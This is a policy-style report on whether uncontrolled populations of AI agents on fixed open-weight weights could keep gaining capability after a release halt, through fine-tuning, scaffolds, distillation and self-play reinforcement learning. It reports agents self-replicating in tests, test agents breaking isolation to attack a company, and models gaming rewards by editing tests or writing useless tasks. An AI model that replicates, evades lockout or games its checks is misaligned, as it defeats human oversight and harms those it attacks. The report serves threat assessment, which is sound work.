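# How far a population of AI agents could improve fixed open-weight models without any new release

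## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter because its weights are public. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set by training. Users can reach a closed model only through its provider's service, which gives them the model's outputs but not its weights. The provider can suspend a user's account or switch the model off, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it.

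An AI agent is a model that works through a task step by step with tools such as a browser or a command line, mostly without a person directing it. An agent population is a large number of these agents running on downloaded weights, outside anyone's control and paying for their own computing. In a release halt, developers stop publishing new, stronger open-weight models, but the existing ones stay in circulation. The agents could then still train the weights they have, build better software around them, or learn from the outputs of closed models. The question is whether the population's capability could keep rising in these ways, and how far.

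The answer would help policymakers decide whether to limit open-weight releases. In November 2026, Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report on AI agents that keep themselves running. According to Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, he wants the United States to lead an international effort to limit such releases, a proposal that has drawbacks and opponents. If halting releases caps what a population of agents can do, defenders face a problem of roughly known size, but if it only slows the agents' improvement, defenders need a plan for using the extra time.

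### How developers make a model and what a downloader can change

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over a very large collection of text and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The result is called a base model. If someone types "What is the capital of France?" into a base model, it may produce four more quiz questions, because such text often continues that way. The model's parameters may well encode the answer, but developers have not yet trained the model to answer questions.

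Post-training is all the training a model gets after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example outputs, such as good answers to a few thousand questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes attempts, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that score well. Programming suits RL because the score can come from a verifier, an automatic check of whether an attempt succeeded. For example, a test suite can check whether a function the model wrote passes or fails. A finished release is an open-weight model that its developer publishes after post-training. Agents that start from a finished release have a more useful model, but the developer has already made some of the improvements they might have hoped to make.

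Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change all of its weights. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) stress that fine-tuning adds capabilities without the prohibitive expense of pretraining. They give the example of a volunteer group that adapts a general model to a local language its developer neglected. Such a group need not train the whole model. Low-rank adaptation, a method from 2021, trains a small set of added numbers instead of the full weights. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, it cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of about 10,000, to tens of millions, and seemed to do about as well as full training. Chan and colleagues also describe ways to merge separately trained versions of one model. Researchers combined a version trained on a language with a version trained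 on a task, and the result could do the task in that language. Copies of an agent that train on different things might therefore pool what they gain, although Chan and colleagues call merging on the scale of whole expert domains highly speculative.

A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a working loop. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built one for two released models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and told the models to copy themselves. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, the scaffold consisted of tools, system prompts (standing instructions) and a "thinking model", and it let the language model operate a computer. Over ten trials, the Llama model produced a working copy 50% of the time and the Qwen model 90% of the time. Neither could have done so without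 the tools. The researchers changed no weights, so the improvement came entirely from ordinary software, which they had built for this task.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For example, someone might give a strong closed model ten thousand mathematics problems, save its worked solutions and fine-tune a weaker open-weight model on them. Lianhe Zaobao's *Anthropic警告小型AI年底前或能自我复制 扩散风险升高* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all complain that competitors use distillation to copy advanced abilities more cheaply and quickly. How much the student gains was already in dispute in 2023. Chan and colleagues cite some studies in which a larger model's example outputs drastically improved a small one, and others in which the small model sounded better but was hardly more accurate. Unlike the other routes, distillation brings in new capability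 from outside the population, so developers who stop publishing weights still leave a source of improvement open if they sell access to closed models.

### What "capped" and "slowed" mean

*C(t)* is the population's capability *t* years after the halt. Growth is capped if *C(t)* approaches some fixed level *L*, however long the population works. Growth is slowed if *C(t)* keeps rising without approaching any such level, but more slowly than it did while new weights were still arriving. The definition of slowed growth has to exclude approaching a fixed level because a capped curve can also keep rising forever, by smaller and smaller amounts, without reaching *L*.

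A capped population and a slowed one can look the same early on. In an invented example, the capped population gains 10 × (1 − e^(−t)) points after *t* years, and the slowed one gains 10 × ln(1 + t). After three months each has gained 2.2 points. After a year the gains are 6.3 and 6.9, a gap that a noisy test could easily hide. After ten years they are 10 and 24. A few months of watching real agents improve would therefore not show which case applies. Judging that requires looking at what drives each route to improvement and whether it runs out of anything.

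The choice of scale can also unintentionally determine the answer. A test scored in per cent has a maximum of 100, so every population eventually looks capped on it. A scale with no upper limit avoids this problem. One example is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that an agent completes half the time.

Any one set of weights almost certainly has a cap on its capability, because a network with a fixed number of parameters can store only so much. But that cap may be far above what the agents can do today, so the answer "capped" is useful only with estimates of how far the limit, *L*, lies above the starting level and how long the agents would need to get most of the way there. The distance is the headroom, which is the capability that further work could still draw out of the weights or add to them. The storage limit does not apply to a scaffold, because the notes,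 tools and programs that agents accumulate outside the weights take up no room inside them.

Capability can mean an absolute level, which is the set of tasks the agents can do. It can also mean distance to the frontier, the most capable models in existence at a given date, whether open or closed. Defenders may have frontier models, so this distance helps predict who would win a contest. A halt to open-weight releases cuts the population off from stronger weights but leaves closed developers free to carry on, so the agents could improve every month in absolute terms and still fall further behind the frontier. Defenders who depend on open-weight models would fall behind too.

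Whether the agents' absolute capability or their distance from the frontier matters depends on the target. Distance matters against a company that uses frontier models to find and fix its own weak points, because the company gets harder to attack as the frontier advances. A cheap Android TV box whose maker never sends out an update will be as easy to break into in three years as it is today, however far the frontier moves ahead, so what matters there is the agents' absolute capability. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* explains that Anthropic chose devices of this sort for replication tests in October 2026 because they are typically poorly secured.

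### Where the question comes from

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, traces the worry to its own 2023 term "autonomous replication and adaptation". The question of growth without new weights is clearest in a piece of forecasting fiction, Ånestrand's (2025) *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*. It is an alternative to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress. In this scenario, which branches off in mid-2026, a developer publishes the weights of a model that can copy itself from one cloud server to another. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others release it deliberately with starting money. By November 2026 about 100,000 instances are running, and 70% of them do nothing but earn income.

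Ånestrand writes that the agents' only means of self-improvement at that stage are "fine-tuning and improved scaffolding". Some gather in online communities to work on AI development but make little progress. Experts in the story reassure the public that the agents lack the computing power for meaningful advances. In a companion post, *what if agent 4 breaks out*, he calls the AIs of this period too dumb to matter much.

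The situation changes when new weights become available. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, a far stronger model belonging to the fictional company OpenBrain, and the United States responds by deploying Agent-2 for cyberwarfare. A cloud provider, or one of its employees, notices the model running on rented machines, extracts the weights and sells access. Other people persuade some Agent-2 instances to hand over their weights. Within a month of the deployment, anyone with enough computing power can run Agent-2, and it replaces most of the old population as the total grows to about a million. OpenBrain publishes the model in April. Later in the year a still stronger system, Agent-4, escapes and starts building its own successor.

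Without the new weights, Ånestrand's story stops at November 2026. The agents could still multiply, since copying needs only money and machines, but this report is about growth in ability, which greater numbers help only indirectly, by paying for more training and more attempts. In Ånestrand's account, the improvement still possible would be small. He may be right, but he is assuming how much fine-tuning and scaffolding can do, and that assumption needs checking against experiments.

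The story also shows that "no stronger weights" is a stricter condition than a release halt. A halt would have prevented the publication in April, but by then the theft and the leaks had already put Agent-2 into general circulation, so anyone applying the answer to a real policy has to account for the chance of a leak. Ånestrand's first wave becomes more dangerous than its skill would suggest by choosing targets with weaker defences. Its agents hack about as well as human professionals and most of their attacks fail, so they turn to organisations that human attackers usually leave alone, such as disaster relief operations.

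### Whether such a population exists

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a self-sustaining agent population. The closest real event is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation during a test, found a shared channel, and roughly 700 of them attacked the company. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* compares this with a definition from researchers in Singapore and Berkeley, under which a self-sovereign agent earns revenue, holds its own funds, buys its own computing and replicates in order to persist. The July agents did none of these things. They carried on for days after Hugging Face locked them out, but somebody else paid for every machine they used. Their weights never left OpenAI's hardware, and Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* concludes that they were rogue without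 being "truly sovereign". They also ran on closed weights, whereas this report considers open-weight models. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, similarly concludes that AI agents have broken into systems and out of their test environments, but that full escape remains hypothetical.

Agents have done more in laboratory tests, where conditions are easier. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a security research group, had an agent based on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 break into a series of prepared computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and leave a running copy of itself in each country. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the best models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. Both figures are for Anthropic's closed Claude models, which have no access to their own weights and so installed Qwen's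 on the target machine. Palisade had weakened the defences and told the agents which machines to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, says in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that no one has done this "in the wild, as far as I know".

In Anthropic's own tests in October, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole replication sequence on a network with some security steps removed. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters managed many of the steps but struggled to complete the sequence. The Straits Times also reports the company's projection that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. But small models have improved historically because developers kept publishing new ones, which a release halt would stop. Ciaran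 Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario reasonable to consider and put its likelihood somewhere above zero but short of guaranteed.

Copying is the easier part. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së* reports that researchers still see getting and paying for servers as serious obstacles. In RepliBench, a set of replication tests from Britain's AI Security Institute, models struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long periods. Hayum likewise treats sovereign agents, and the possibility that they train more capable successors, as something to prepare for. He mentions Conway, a platform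 launched in February 2026. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, Conway's developers claimed to have built an AI that could provide for itself, reproduce and evolve without human help. They were describing their own product, and Hayum notes that agents were still limited at the time.

None of this rules out a small population that is deliberately hiding, but it does mean there is no record of growth. The estimate therefore has to come from how much researchers have improved fixed open-weight models under ordinary conditions, and from how well agents do the same work.

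The report starts with what a released model can already do, because some apparent growth may be ability that was in the weights when they were downloaded. It then covers reinforcement learning on tasks that the agents set themselves, and the dispute over whether a model's original training limits what this can achieve. Next come better scaffolds and repeated attempts, which leave the weights unchanged, and then distillation, which depends on what output is available from closed models. All of this concerns what skilled people can achieve. Separate evidence is needed on whether agents have the skill to do their own post-training, and on their access to computing, money and ways to work together. The estimate of whether a halt caps growth or slows it comes last because it depends on all of these.

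## Measuring what the released model can already do

Growth is the difference between two measurements, so if a test puts the starting level 10 points too low, the growth comes out 10 points too high.

### Base models and finished releases

After a release halt, the gain that counts is the agents' improvement over the developer's finished release of a model, rather than over the base model. Suppose the base model solves 10% of a set of programming tasks and the finished release solves 60%. If agents download the base model and train it to reach 55%, they gain 45 points over the base model but are still 5 points below the finished release, which they could have downloaded instead. Experiments that start from base models, such as PostTrainBench, which tests agents' skill at post-training, can therefore show large gains that would add nothing to the best weights in circulation.

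Developers, at least, can still improve a finished release somewhat. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Kimi blog describes as the earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more compute spent on post-training. Moonshot used reinforcement learning across hundreds of types of tasks. On the company's own test of long coding jobs, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

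Evidence from outside the company supports this. Agent Arena, a public ranking, draws on users' reactions and failed commands in real sessions to estimate how far a model performs above or below average. According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, K3 scored 0.9% above average and K3.1 Pro scored 5.1% above, based on more than 17,500 sessions for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot also replaced some of the model's attention layers, the parts that relate one piece of a text to another, so K3.1 Pro is not purely the result of further training the same weights. Producing it also took a company's computing power and engineers.

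### Which models lead and how far they trail

In early December 2026, K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model on broad measures. Researchers usually express its distance from the frontier as a lag, the time since a closed model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts K3.1 Pro's lag at 93 days on 3 December. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

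Earlier figures are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Eight points is about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had put the gap at three months, or around 7 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a gap of 5 points on 1 September. Mozilla also estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of task a model can complete, which means that closed models handle tasks roughly 1.74 times as long.

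K3.1 Pro's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Over the next 29 days it grew to 93 days, because a model that nobody improves falls one day further behind every day. A population of agents that made no improvements after a release halt would fall behind at the same rate.

The lag looks longer in hacking, which matters more for agents that have to find machines to run on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost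 seven months older.

The long exercise is closer to what a self-sustaining agent would need to do, but AISI treats it as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. AISI also cannot tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going.

Newer tests have not shortened the estimated lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks for GLM-5.3 in October. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

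The choice of tests can change the measured gap between closed and open-weight models as much as a new model does. In October the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60% of it relies on questions or answers that it keeps secret. The gap between the best model of each kind went from 3 points to 12, with K3.1 Pro at 46 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The company also changed several of the tests, so secrecy may not account for all of the difference. By November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65. Yet PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* had described the gap as narrowing, partly because K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research.

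A population of agents can start from the best open-weight model only if the agents can run it. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. IT之家 puts its files at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which is far more than a home computer can handle. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took a year or less to reach frontier performance, so agents confined to such machines might start up to a year behind.

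### Putting different gains on one scale

Giving a model a web browser might raise its score on one test by 8 points, and fine-tuning might raise its score on another by 15. To compare such improvements, Davidson and co-authors proposed the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the amount of computation used in pretraining to get the same improvement.

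Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds *b* points to the score on some test. A technique that adds *d* points then has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(*d*/*b*). If *b* is 10, a scaffold that adds 7 points equals a fivefold increase in compute. If *b* is 20, the same 7 points equal only a 2.2-fold increase. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends heavily on how well researchers know the effect of compute on that test.

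Davidson and co-authors used published results, not new experiments, to compare the gains from more training compute with those from tools, prompting, scaffolding, selecting among several answers, and fine-tuning on generated data. Most of these techniques helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Chan and colleagues cited the work that year as a sign that such additions could advance the frontier itself.

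Those gains were measured on 2023 models, and a population starting today could not expect to repeat them, because developers have since built many of the techniques into their releases. Models once had to be prompted to reason step by step, for example, and current ones do it without being asked. A fivefold increase in training compute is also a different quantity with today's methods than with those of 2023, because newer models can score higher with less compute. In Epoch AI's table, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126 and took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 calculations to train. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148 and took about a quarter as many.

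Gains from different techniques don't always multiply. Two techniques that each give a fivefold gain produce a 25-fold gain together only if they fix different mistakes.

Moonshot's own comparison of K3.1 Pro with its rivals, which IT之家 reproduces, has more recent data on how gains vary with the starting model. It includes ZeroBench, a set of hard questions about images. The table shows the percentage of these questions that each model answered correctly at least once in five attempts, first unaided and then able to run Python code.

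| Model | Unaided | With Python | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23 | 51 | 28 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 35 | 59 | 24 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 39 | 63 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43 | 61 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52 | 58 | 6 |

The better a model did unaided, the less it gained from the tool. This result comes from one test of five models, but it shows the danger of assuming that a technique will help a strong model as much as a weak one. It also suggests that open-weight models may still have more to gain from tools than closed ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions, tools added 16 to 20 points for three open-weight models and 4 to 8 points for three closed ones.

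### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose a model solves a task in 2% of its attempts. The chance that it fails 100 independent attempts in a row is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so it has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. On a set of tasks like this one, pass@1 is 2% and pass@100 is about 87%.

If the agents have a verifier that recognises a correct solution, they can run the model 100 times, keep one attempt that passes, and so deliver a working solution 87% of the time. Anyone who sees only the delivered solutions will conclude that the model has become much more capable, although its weights have not changed.

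This requires a good verifier. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct attempt but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of a hundred attempts, two correct solutions and about five wrong ones will pass on average, so one picked at random from these is right only 29% of the time. Improving the verifier would raise the agents' success rate from 29% towards 87% without any change to the model.

Training can have a similar effect. If RL teaches the model to produce on its first attempt a solution it used to produce once in fifty, pass@1 might rise from 2% to 80% while pass@100 hardly moves. Researchers dispute whether RL does more than this. Even if it does not, the improvement is useful, since a hundred attempts take a hundred times as much compute as one, and an agent that fails 99 times on a guarded network will probably get noticed. But unlike new ability, this improvement stops once pass@1 reaches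 100% on the tasks the model could already sometimes solve.

The calculation works for a single task but is badly wrong when applied to a test's average score. K3.1 Pro correctly answers 29.8% of the ZeroBench questions on an average unaided attempt. If it had a 29.8% chance on every question, it would get 83% of them right at least once in five attempts, but it actually gets 39%. It is right about three times in four on the questions it can solve at all, and fails every time on the rest. More attempts would therefore help it much less than you would expect from its average score. Testers have to run the unchanged model many times on each task to find its true starting level.

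### Errors that make a gain look larger

Testers can underrate the starting model by prompting it badly. A model may work out the right number but write it in a sentence when the marking software accepts only the number. A little fine-tuning teaches it the format and its score jumps, though it has learned nothing about the subject. Testers can detect this by reading the answers marked wrong, since many of them will be correct. The gain also shrinks when the original model gets a few examples of the required format, along with the same tools and reasoning length as the fine-tuned one. AISI says that its cyber tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up to them. If agents later did that tuning, the higher scores would look like growth in the models' abilities when compared with AISI's figures.

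A model can also score well because it saw the test questions during training. Agents that gather training material from the web could easily collect such questions by accident. The usual sign is a lower score on newly written questions of the same kind, but such a drop can be hard to interpret. On the full version of Humanity's Last Exam, K3.1 Pro scores 51.1% and GPT-6 Astra 53.6%, according to a comparison in IT之家. On a refined set of 1,000 questions, K3.1 Pro falls to 39.4% while Astra rises to 65.8%. K3.1 Pro may have memorised answers, or faulty questions in the original may have hidden a real difference between the two models.

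Chance also produces gains. A model's score varies from run to run, and if the standard deviation is 2 points, the best of 20 runs will average 3.7 points above the model's true level. A team that saves 20 checkpoints (copies of the weights from different points in training) and reports the best one gains those points without improving the model. For comparison, Moonshot's gain from K3 to K3.1 Pro on its long coding test was 5.25 points. A lucky score falls back when someone repeats the test, and it does not carry over to a held-out test, one that played no part in the training or the choice of checkpoint. Published uncertainty ranges also help readers judge whether a difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with a range of 148 to 159, and GPT-5.5 at 158.2, with a range of 155 to 166, so the ranges overlap even though the scores are almost 7 points apart.

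Finally, a real gain on a narrow test may be weak evidence of improvement elsewhere. In Moonshot's comparison, K3.1 Pro comes within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line work, but scores 31.5% against Opus's 65% on Program Bench, another coding test. Agents that trained for the first test could match the frontier on it and still be far behind on the second. Evaluators can catch this by choosing a wide range of tests before training starts and reporting all the results afterwards, including scores that stayed flat or fell.

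## How reinforcement learning on self-chosen tasks works

Moonshot used reinforcement learning to turn Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro, and agents with a copy of the weights could try to continue that training. The methods are public, but the agents would be short of practice tasks and reliable ways to score their attempts. Developers have mostly got both from people. Since 2025, several research groups have had models write their own tasks instead, and their results are the best available guide to how far a population could get by practising alone.

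### One training step

Most of these groups use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or something close to it. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of dates, and a test suite serves as the verifier. The model writes eight attempts, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. Two attempts pass the tests and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The training software then calculates each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group:

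*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, *μ* is the group's average reward and *σ* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With two successes in eight, *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which describes the training of a reasoning model, defines *σ* this way. Some software uses a slightly different standard deviation and gets +1.62 and −0.54, but the difference matters little in practice.

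Finally, the software adjusts the weights to make every token (a word or piece of a word) in the two successful attempts a little more likely and every token in the six failures a little less likely, in proportion to the advantage. GRPO limits how far one step can push a token's probability, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The process then repeats with new tasks.

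GRPO also uses fairly little memory. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it uses the group's average score instead of training a second copy of the model to predict scores. However, all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage. If an attempt contains nine good steps and one fatal mistake, training discourages all ten. This evens out over many attempts because good steps appear more often in successful ones, but longer tasks need more attempts for this to happen.

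### Why difficulty matters

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. For a task that the model solves with probability *p*, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 1 − *p*^8 − (1 − *p*)^8.

| Success rate on the task | Groups of eight with both successes and failures |
|---|---|
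| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the agents would have to make about 1,000 attempts to get a single group they could learn from. This is one reason researchers dispute whether RL can give a model new abilities. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a partial fix: collect attempts with a non-zero advantage and update the weights only when there are enough of them. That makes each update useful, but the agents still have to run all the attempts they learn nothing from.

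Training also reinforces rare successes most strongly. A single success among eight attempts has an advantage of +2.65, while two successes have +1.73 each. This helps if the success is real. But if the verifier occasionally passes a wrong answer, the one "success" on a very hard task will often be a mistake, and training will reinforce it strongly.

As a model improves, tasks it used to solve half the time become easy, and it stops learning from them. A fixed set of tasks therefore eventually stops being useful for training. To keep improving, a population of agents would need a supply of tasks that got harder at about the rate the agents got better.

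### Which abilities would grow first

Programming and mathematics suit this kind of training best. A computer can check a numerical answer instantly and often run a test suite in seconds, so agents could make thousands of attempts a day and trust most of the scores. Security exercises on practice machines are similar, because each attempt either gains access or fails.

Paid work is harder to learn from because payment may arrive days later and depends on what the client thinks of the result. A client also wants only one finished job, so there is no group of eight attempts to compare. Random errors in the score mainly slow learning. If clients paid for 80% of good work and 30% of bad work, the average score for good work would be only half a point higher than for bad work, instead of a full point, and the agents would need many more jobs to learn which habits earn payment. Consistent errors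 do more damage, since the agents will learn to sound confident if clients pay more readily for reports that do.

In a long project, such as keeping a business going for three months, success is rare and its cause is hard to identify. If each attempt takes a week and 1% succeed, getting a group of eight attempts that includes both successes and failures would take around 100 agent-weeks. A population of 100,000, the size in Ånestrand's scenario, could do that by working in parallel, but it would still have to work out which of an agent's thousands of actions caused the success. Splitting the project into stages with their own checks would help if the agents chose stages that lead to success.

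The agents would therefore probably improve first at coding, mathematics and short technical exercises, and later, if at all, at dealing with people and carrying out long plans. Open-weight models already show this imbalance. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by more on the long network attack than on short hacking tasks. Passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long periods, which models struggled with in RepliBench, are also hard to practise thousands of times with quick scoring. A population's coding results could therefore improve well before its ability to survive does.

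### Models that set their own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model both write and solve small programming puzzles. Each puzzle required the model to predict a program's output for a given input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fitted a set of examples. The software ran each proposed program in Python to find the correct answer, and discarded programs that crashed or gave different results when run twice. The reward for writing a puzzle was 1 minus the model's success rate at solving it, so harder puzzles got a higher reward, except that puzzles it never solved got none.

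Training started from one example, a program that returns its input. It raised the average score of Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-7B on coding and mathematics tests from 39.8 to 46.8. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the finished release that Alibaba made from the same base model, scored 46.7, so agents that repeated the experiment would have ended up with a model about as good as one they could have downloaded. Starting from Alibaba's coding version of the base model worked better, raising the average from 40.2 to 50.4.

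Larger models gained more. The coding versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. On tests similar to the training puzzles, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps. The practice also carried over to a different subject: the 7-billion coding model gained 15.2 points in mathematics and only 5.0 in coding. That is encouraging for the method, but both subjects have definite answers, so the result is weak evidence about paid work or long projects.

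Zhao and colleagues also changed how the advantage is calculated, comparing each attempt with the average for its type of task instead of with other attempts at the same task. A population could do the same with paid jobs, such as by comparing one translation with other translations, although mixing easy and hard jobs would make the comparison noisy.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without even a Python interpreter in *R-Zero*. One copy of a base model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another copy, the Solver, answers each question ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger gets the highest reward when half of the Solver's answers match the most common one, and the Solver trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten match it.

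The first of *R-Zero*'s three rounds produced most of the improvement in average mathematics scores, about 84% of the total gain for Qwen3-4B-Base and 76% for the 8-billion-parameter model. According to the project page, the smaller model's score rose from 42.6 to 48.1 in the first round, then to 48.4 and 49.1. The larger model's score rose from 49.2 to 53.4, then to 53.8 and 54.7.

The gains outside mathematics are less certain because the project page and the paper report different starting scores. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the project page reports that the 4-billion-parameter model scored 37.4 before training and 51.5 after three rounds. In the paper, the same base model starts at 50.6 and reaches 55.5. The gain is about 14 points on the project page and about 5 in the paper, mostly because the base model scored higher in the paper.

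Further rounds eventually made the models worse. Huang and colleagues found that their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for three. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same method on the 4-billion-parameter model for 15 rounds in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. Its accuracy peaked at round 4, plateaued, and began to decline at round 9. They saw the same pattern with five other methods.

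### Practice on real software

A model that practises only on its own ideas has little access to new information. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical person who can learn only by typing into a Python interpreter. That person could master every detail of Python but would never discover most of what real programs contain.

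Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had a model practise on existing software projects. In one role, the model deletes or reverts parts of a working program, writes a script to run the program's tests, and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the damage. In the other, it sees which tests it must restore and tries to repair the code. Automatic checks confirm that the original program passes, the damaged one fails, and every altered file contributes to the failure. Failed repairs become new, messier bugs for another attempt.

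The training started from a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model. It raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The test problems were described in ordinary English, although the model had seen no such descriptions in this training. The model also beat a version trained for the same number of steps on tasks and tests prepared by people. Evaluation noise was about 2 points, so the overall gain is probably real, but small differences between versions of the method may not be.

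This is the most relevant result for an agent population, because public code will remain available after a release halt. But Wei and colleagues deliberately chose a checkpoint from before Meta's own reinforcement learning, so the finished release probably already had some of the 10.4-point improvement.

Improvement continued through all 150 training steps, and Zhao and colleagues' larger models were still gaining after 200. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model peaked after 45 to 60 steps of Solver training. The steps were not the same size and the models differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it fits the idea that rewards based on running real code stay reliable for longer than rewards based on a vote among the model's own answers.

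Newer systems rely more on outside resources such as search engines, tools and teacher models. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains one copy of a model to write questions and another to answer them with a search engine, and *Agent0* uses a similar pair of agents with tools. *SWE-growth* (2026) adds a teacher model to the bug-repair method and trains the bug writer to produce bugs that the student can learn from by watching the teacher. After two rounds, the student solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Pro, 2.8 percentage points more than with self-play without a teacher. A population would need a teacher better than its own model to benefit in the same way, and after a halt most better models would be closed.

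### Rewards without improvement

Training raises a model's score, but the model can sometimes score well without doing the task. With majority voting, for example, a model that gives the same answer to every question earns the full reward because all its attempts agree. Researchers have seen this happen when a model trains on its own labels for too long. It ignores the question, gives a stock answer and fails completely on real tests.

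In programming tasks, a model could cheat by changing the tests instead of fixing the program, or by finding the original code in the project's version history. Wei and colleagues prevented both by restoring the original test files before scoring and deleting the history before each repair. These protections are simple, but agents doing their own training would have to spot the loopholes in their own set-up.

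A model that writes the tasks can also exploit the reward. It earns the most for tasks of a certain difficulty, so it could write a test that passes at random with the right probability. The task would appear to have the ideal difficulty, but the solver would have nothing to learn from it. The model could also write only long multiplication problems and add digits whenever the solver improved. Wei and colleagues present these as theoretical problems that a sufficiently clever task-writer would cause.

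In a small Stanford student project, *CS224R Final Report*, the task-writer similarly settled on a single hard level of an arithmetic puzzle. The solver reached 40.5% accuracy, compared with 59.0% for a solver trained on a fixed set of problems.

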